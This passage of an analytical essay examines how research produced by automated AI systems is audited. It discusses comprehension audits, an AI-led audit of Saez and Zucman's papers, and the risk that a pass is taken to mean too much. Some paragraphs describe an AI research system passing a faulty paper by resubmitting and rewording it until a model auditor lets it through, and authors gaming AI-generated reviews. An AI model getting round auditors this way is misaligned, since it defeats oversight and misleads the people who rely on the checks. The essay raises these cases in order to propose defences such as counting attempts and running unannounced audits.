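Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems*, looked for this and two related problems in 21 AI research systems:

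| Problem | Systems with the full problem | Systems with a partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A single score decides what counts as progress | 17 | 4 |
| Validation comes from inside the system, from models of the same family or from benchmark scores | 15 | 6 |
| The work ends in a score or paper, with no regular way for other researchers to challenge or reuse it | 19 | 2 |

None of the 21 had fully solved any of these problems. ARIS partly addresses the second by using a second model family, and AutoResearchClaw partly addresses it by looking up references. The lookup helps only with the fault it targets, and most of AutoResearchClaw's method sections in Google's audit still didn't match the code.

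Wang and colleagues found better arrangements in four systems outside the 21. In one, a mathematician supervises the work and Lean checks the proofs. In another, Robin, a drug candidate counts as validated only after laboratory tests, which are done outside the software but within the same project.

The 21-system review is a position paper. Its labels are judgements about how each system is built, not measurements of how often its results are wrong, and the systems aren't a representative sample. Wang and colleagues would require outside validation only when a claim is about to gain some standing, such as when others will rely on it, which answers the objection that nobody can arrange such validation for every step of an automated project. They also propose recording who validated each claim, how that validator relates to the producer, what evidence the validator inspected, and whether the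 verdict changed what the system did next. Most audits could add this record with little extra work.

### Does anyone understand the work?

A study can pass several audit levels even if nobody responsible for it can explain how it works. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose testing whether those people understand the study, instead of checking its files. They designed the procedure for companies that build frontier AI, where models already write most of the new code.

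An auditor picks a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and studies it before telling the people responsible that it has been chosen. Those people then attend a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, like the oral defence of a thesis. They may use AI to find and display files but not to analyse them or compose answers. Auditors can use AI to prepare for the meeting, but during it they must also rely on their own understanding.

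Someone on the team must thoroughly understand the design, the code's behaviour and the research process. For the findings and their analysis, the team needs good familiarity and has to show that it took proper care. The team doesn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does if nobody in the field can. The auditors look for evidence that the team understood the work when it approved the work, so learning it just before the meeting shouldn't count.

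The result is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A single critical gap causes a failure and pauses the release of any system that depends on the work until the team fixes the gap. Staff can appeal, and a failure shouldn't affect their performance reviews, since fear of punishment would encourage them to hide gaps.

Bodkin and colleagues mainly want to detect a general loss of understanding, which takes fairly few audits if the loss is widespread. If a quarter of all contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 percent would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance.

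Nobody has tested the proposal, so we don't know whether different auditors would give the same team the same grade. A pass also doesn't show that the work is correct, because people can thoroughly understand a method and still not notice a flaw in it. But the meeting could show that a team doesn't understand its own paper, which the other levels miss. The person who set the research area in Fujimura's runs would probably fail a comprehension audit on the finished paper unless they had studied it closely, even if every number in it was right. If someone later found a problem, perhaps nobody could say which other results it affected.

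### The Saez–Zucman dispute

Even when an audit uses models from two vendors, it may still be unclear who chose the target, wrote the instructions or decided what counted as an error. The anonymous website *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman* lists 2,035 problems in 138 papers and rates 147 of those problems as serious enough to change a headline number. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra separately audited each paper, recalculating the main numbers, checking the cited sources and questioning the assumptions. A third agent then tried to refute each complaint, discarded those it refuted and looked for problems both auditors had missed.

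Cowen (2026) publicised the results in a blog post on 28 October. Californians later rejected the wealth tax, a one-off levy on billionaires. According to the website, 703 of the 722 major and moderate problems with a clear direction (97 percent) made the paper's claim look stronger than it should.

According to *Proposición 40*, an opinion column in the Colombian newspaper El Espectador, Zucman replied that many of the supposed errors are choices of method, and that other researchers had discussed the papers and later work had improved on them. The column also says that the Harvard economist Jason Furman used AI to show that the audit was biased. Pielke calls Zucman's response over the top and sees it as an example of the hostility that people who check published work can face. But he also says that replications must themselves be replicable, which is hard here because the auditors have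 not released their code and data.

Zucman's point about method is at least partly right. One entry is a complaint that a paper treats shareholders as paying all corporate tax, whereas government agencies assume that workers and other investors pay some of it. This is a disagreement about assumptions, not a mistake. The auditors themselves classed nearly two-thirds of the serious problems as contested choices.

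The 97 percent figure is also hard to interpret. Honest mistakes should make some claims too strong and others too weak, so such a large imbalance needs an explanation. The economists may have repeatedly made choices that favoured their conclusions. But the third agent graded problems by how far they undermined each paper's headline claim. Correcting an error that made a claim too weak would strengthen the claim, so the agent may have graded such errors as minor, which would exclude them from the count.

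Anyone can check a single complaint against the paper it concerns. To check the totals, outsiders would need the agents' instructions and the complaints the third agent discarded. Until then, the website is a useful list of leads for other economists, but its totals don't establish how unreliable the papers are.

### How a pass comes to mean too much

Even a well-documented audit can mislead if readers take its result too broadly. Lee (2026) warns in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism* about "inference by false ascent", in which people redescribe a narrow measure as a general quality and then use it for purposes it doesn't suit. For example, the journal impact factor began as a way for librarians to choose which journals to buy. People later treated it as a measure of "scientific impact", and then used it to judge individual articles and authors.

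Lee's main example is a set of machine-learning models, published in 2020, that predict whether a study will replicate. The developers trained the models on 96 psychology studies, using the replication teams' judgements of whether each study had replicated. On new studies, the models were right 65 to 78 percent of the time. The developers suggested that the models could improve confidence in research findings, which is a different use from predicting replication.

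The difference matters because the teams judged that 39 percent of the original studies had replicated, but pooling the old and new data gave a significant effect in the original direction for 68 percent. Even a model that predicted the teams' judgements perfectly would therefore differ from the pooled results on at least 29 of every 100 studies. Pooling has its own bias. Lee argues that people have to judge a tool's reliability for a particular purpose, and keep debating whether the tool fits that purpose.

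Readers can make the same mistake with audit levels. They can turn "the code produced this number again" into "the result is reproducible", then into "the result is reliable", and finally into a reason to act on it. A plain statement of what the auditor did is harder to exaggerate than a badge. For the invented document-sorting paper, the auditor might write: "We ran the supplied evaluation script on the saved model and got 84.2 percent. We did not retrain the model or look for test documents in the training data."

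Hullman used a statistical model fitted to psychology studies to calculate what a reader gains from knowing that an exact replication succeeded. Knowing this helped the reader judge whether the effect was large compared with the noise in the data, but not whether the original study had the direction of the effect right. Auditors should therefore state which question a pass is meant to answer.

### What authors would optimise for

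Authors who put their effort into passing checks may neglect whatever the checks don't measure. Hullman is mainly concerned about "epistemic filtering", the use of automated signals to judge scientific value. She expects such filters to reward the wrong things in several cases:

- A demand for robust results could discourage new methods that work very well in some conditions and badly in others. Early research on language models might have suffered from such a rule.
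- A demand for analysis plans fixed in advance favours questions that are easy to specify before anyone has explored the data.
- A demand for replication can reward a stable flaw. A model trained on leaked test data may beat its rivals every time.

Many developers would answer that a person makes the final decision. Hullman doubts this helps much, because the flags still steer that person's attention. If the developers can't say what a flag means for the quality of a paper, the average reviewer is unlikely to know either. Her argument is mostly theoretical, and she doesn't measure how authors respond to such filters. It also applies much less to basic integrity checks, where passing usually requires authors to do something worthwhile, such as supplying code that runs.

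According to Hullman, Baumann and colleagues studied reviews for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 and found that authors could game AI-generated reviews by having AI rewrite the paper, without improving the research. The AI reviews were also less varied than human ones, so a trick that works on one AI reviewer may work on many. Baumann and colleagues want a moratorium on AI-generated reviews until developers show that the reviews resist gaming. Hullman thinks no reviewer that relies on signals authors can manipulate in this way could fully meet that standard.

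An AI research system could get a faulty paper past an auditor by submitting it repeatedly. Suppose a model auditor catches a certain faulty paper 70 percent of the time, and its readings are independent. The paper has a 30 percent chance of passing on one attempt, an 83 percent chance of passing at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.7⁵), and a 97 percent chance in ten. Real readings by one model tend to agree, which would lower the chances for repeated attempts, but rewording the paper between attempts could raise them again.

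This is after-the-fact selection applied to the audit itself. An auditor can limit it by counting every attempt, publishing the number, and asking what changed between a failure and a pass. Correcting the code or withdrawing a claim is a repair, but redescribing the same experiment usually isn't. Someone who plants a fault can choose one that the announced checks are unlikely to find, which is another reason to give some papers an unannounced deep audit.

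### Are unchecked papers worse?

The usual reply to these criticisms is that imperfect checking is better than none. Pielke points out that few people scrutinise most published research. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues cite an average cost of about $365 to reproduce one study at ten leading economics journals, and about $750 per article for the American Economic Association's data editor. They suggest that even their AI-led approach could be useful where nobody can afford a human check. That use is reasonable as long as readers treat a successful run as evidence for the paper and a failed run only as a reason to look again.

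The reply is weaker when readers would have checked the papers anyway, because they may skip that check if a paper passes. Suppose 400 of 1,000 papers are faulty. Without an audit, readers thoroughly check half of the papers and catch 70 percent of the faulty ones in that half, so they find 140. A model auditor with 30 percent recall and a 16 percent false-flag rate, the rates Dong measured for general code, would flag 120 faulty papers and 96 sound ones. A closer look at every flagged paper confirms the 120, but the other 280 faulty papers pass.

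| Share of passed papers that readers still check | Faulty papers found in total |
|---|---|
| Half | 218 |
| One in ten | 140 |
| One in 20 | 130 |
| None | 120 |

The audit helps a lot if readers keep checking papers as often as they did before. If they check fewer than about one in ten of the papers that pass, they find fewer faults than they did without an audit. A pass raises the chance that a paper is sound only from 60 to 64 percent, so it gives readers little reason to check less.

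If nobody would have checked the papers otherwise, all 120 faults caught are a gain, although 96 sound papers are also wrongly flagged and their authors have to respond. The case for weak audits is therefore strongest for the many papers that currently get no checks, and weakest at journals that already employ people to run the code.
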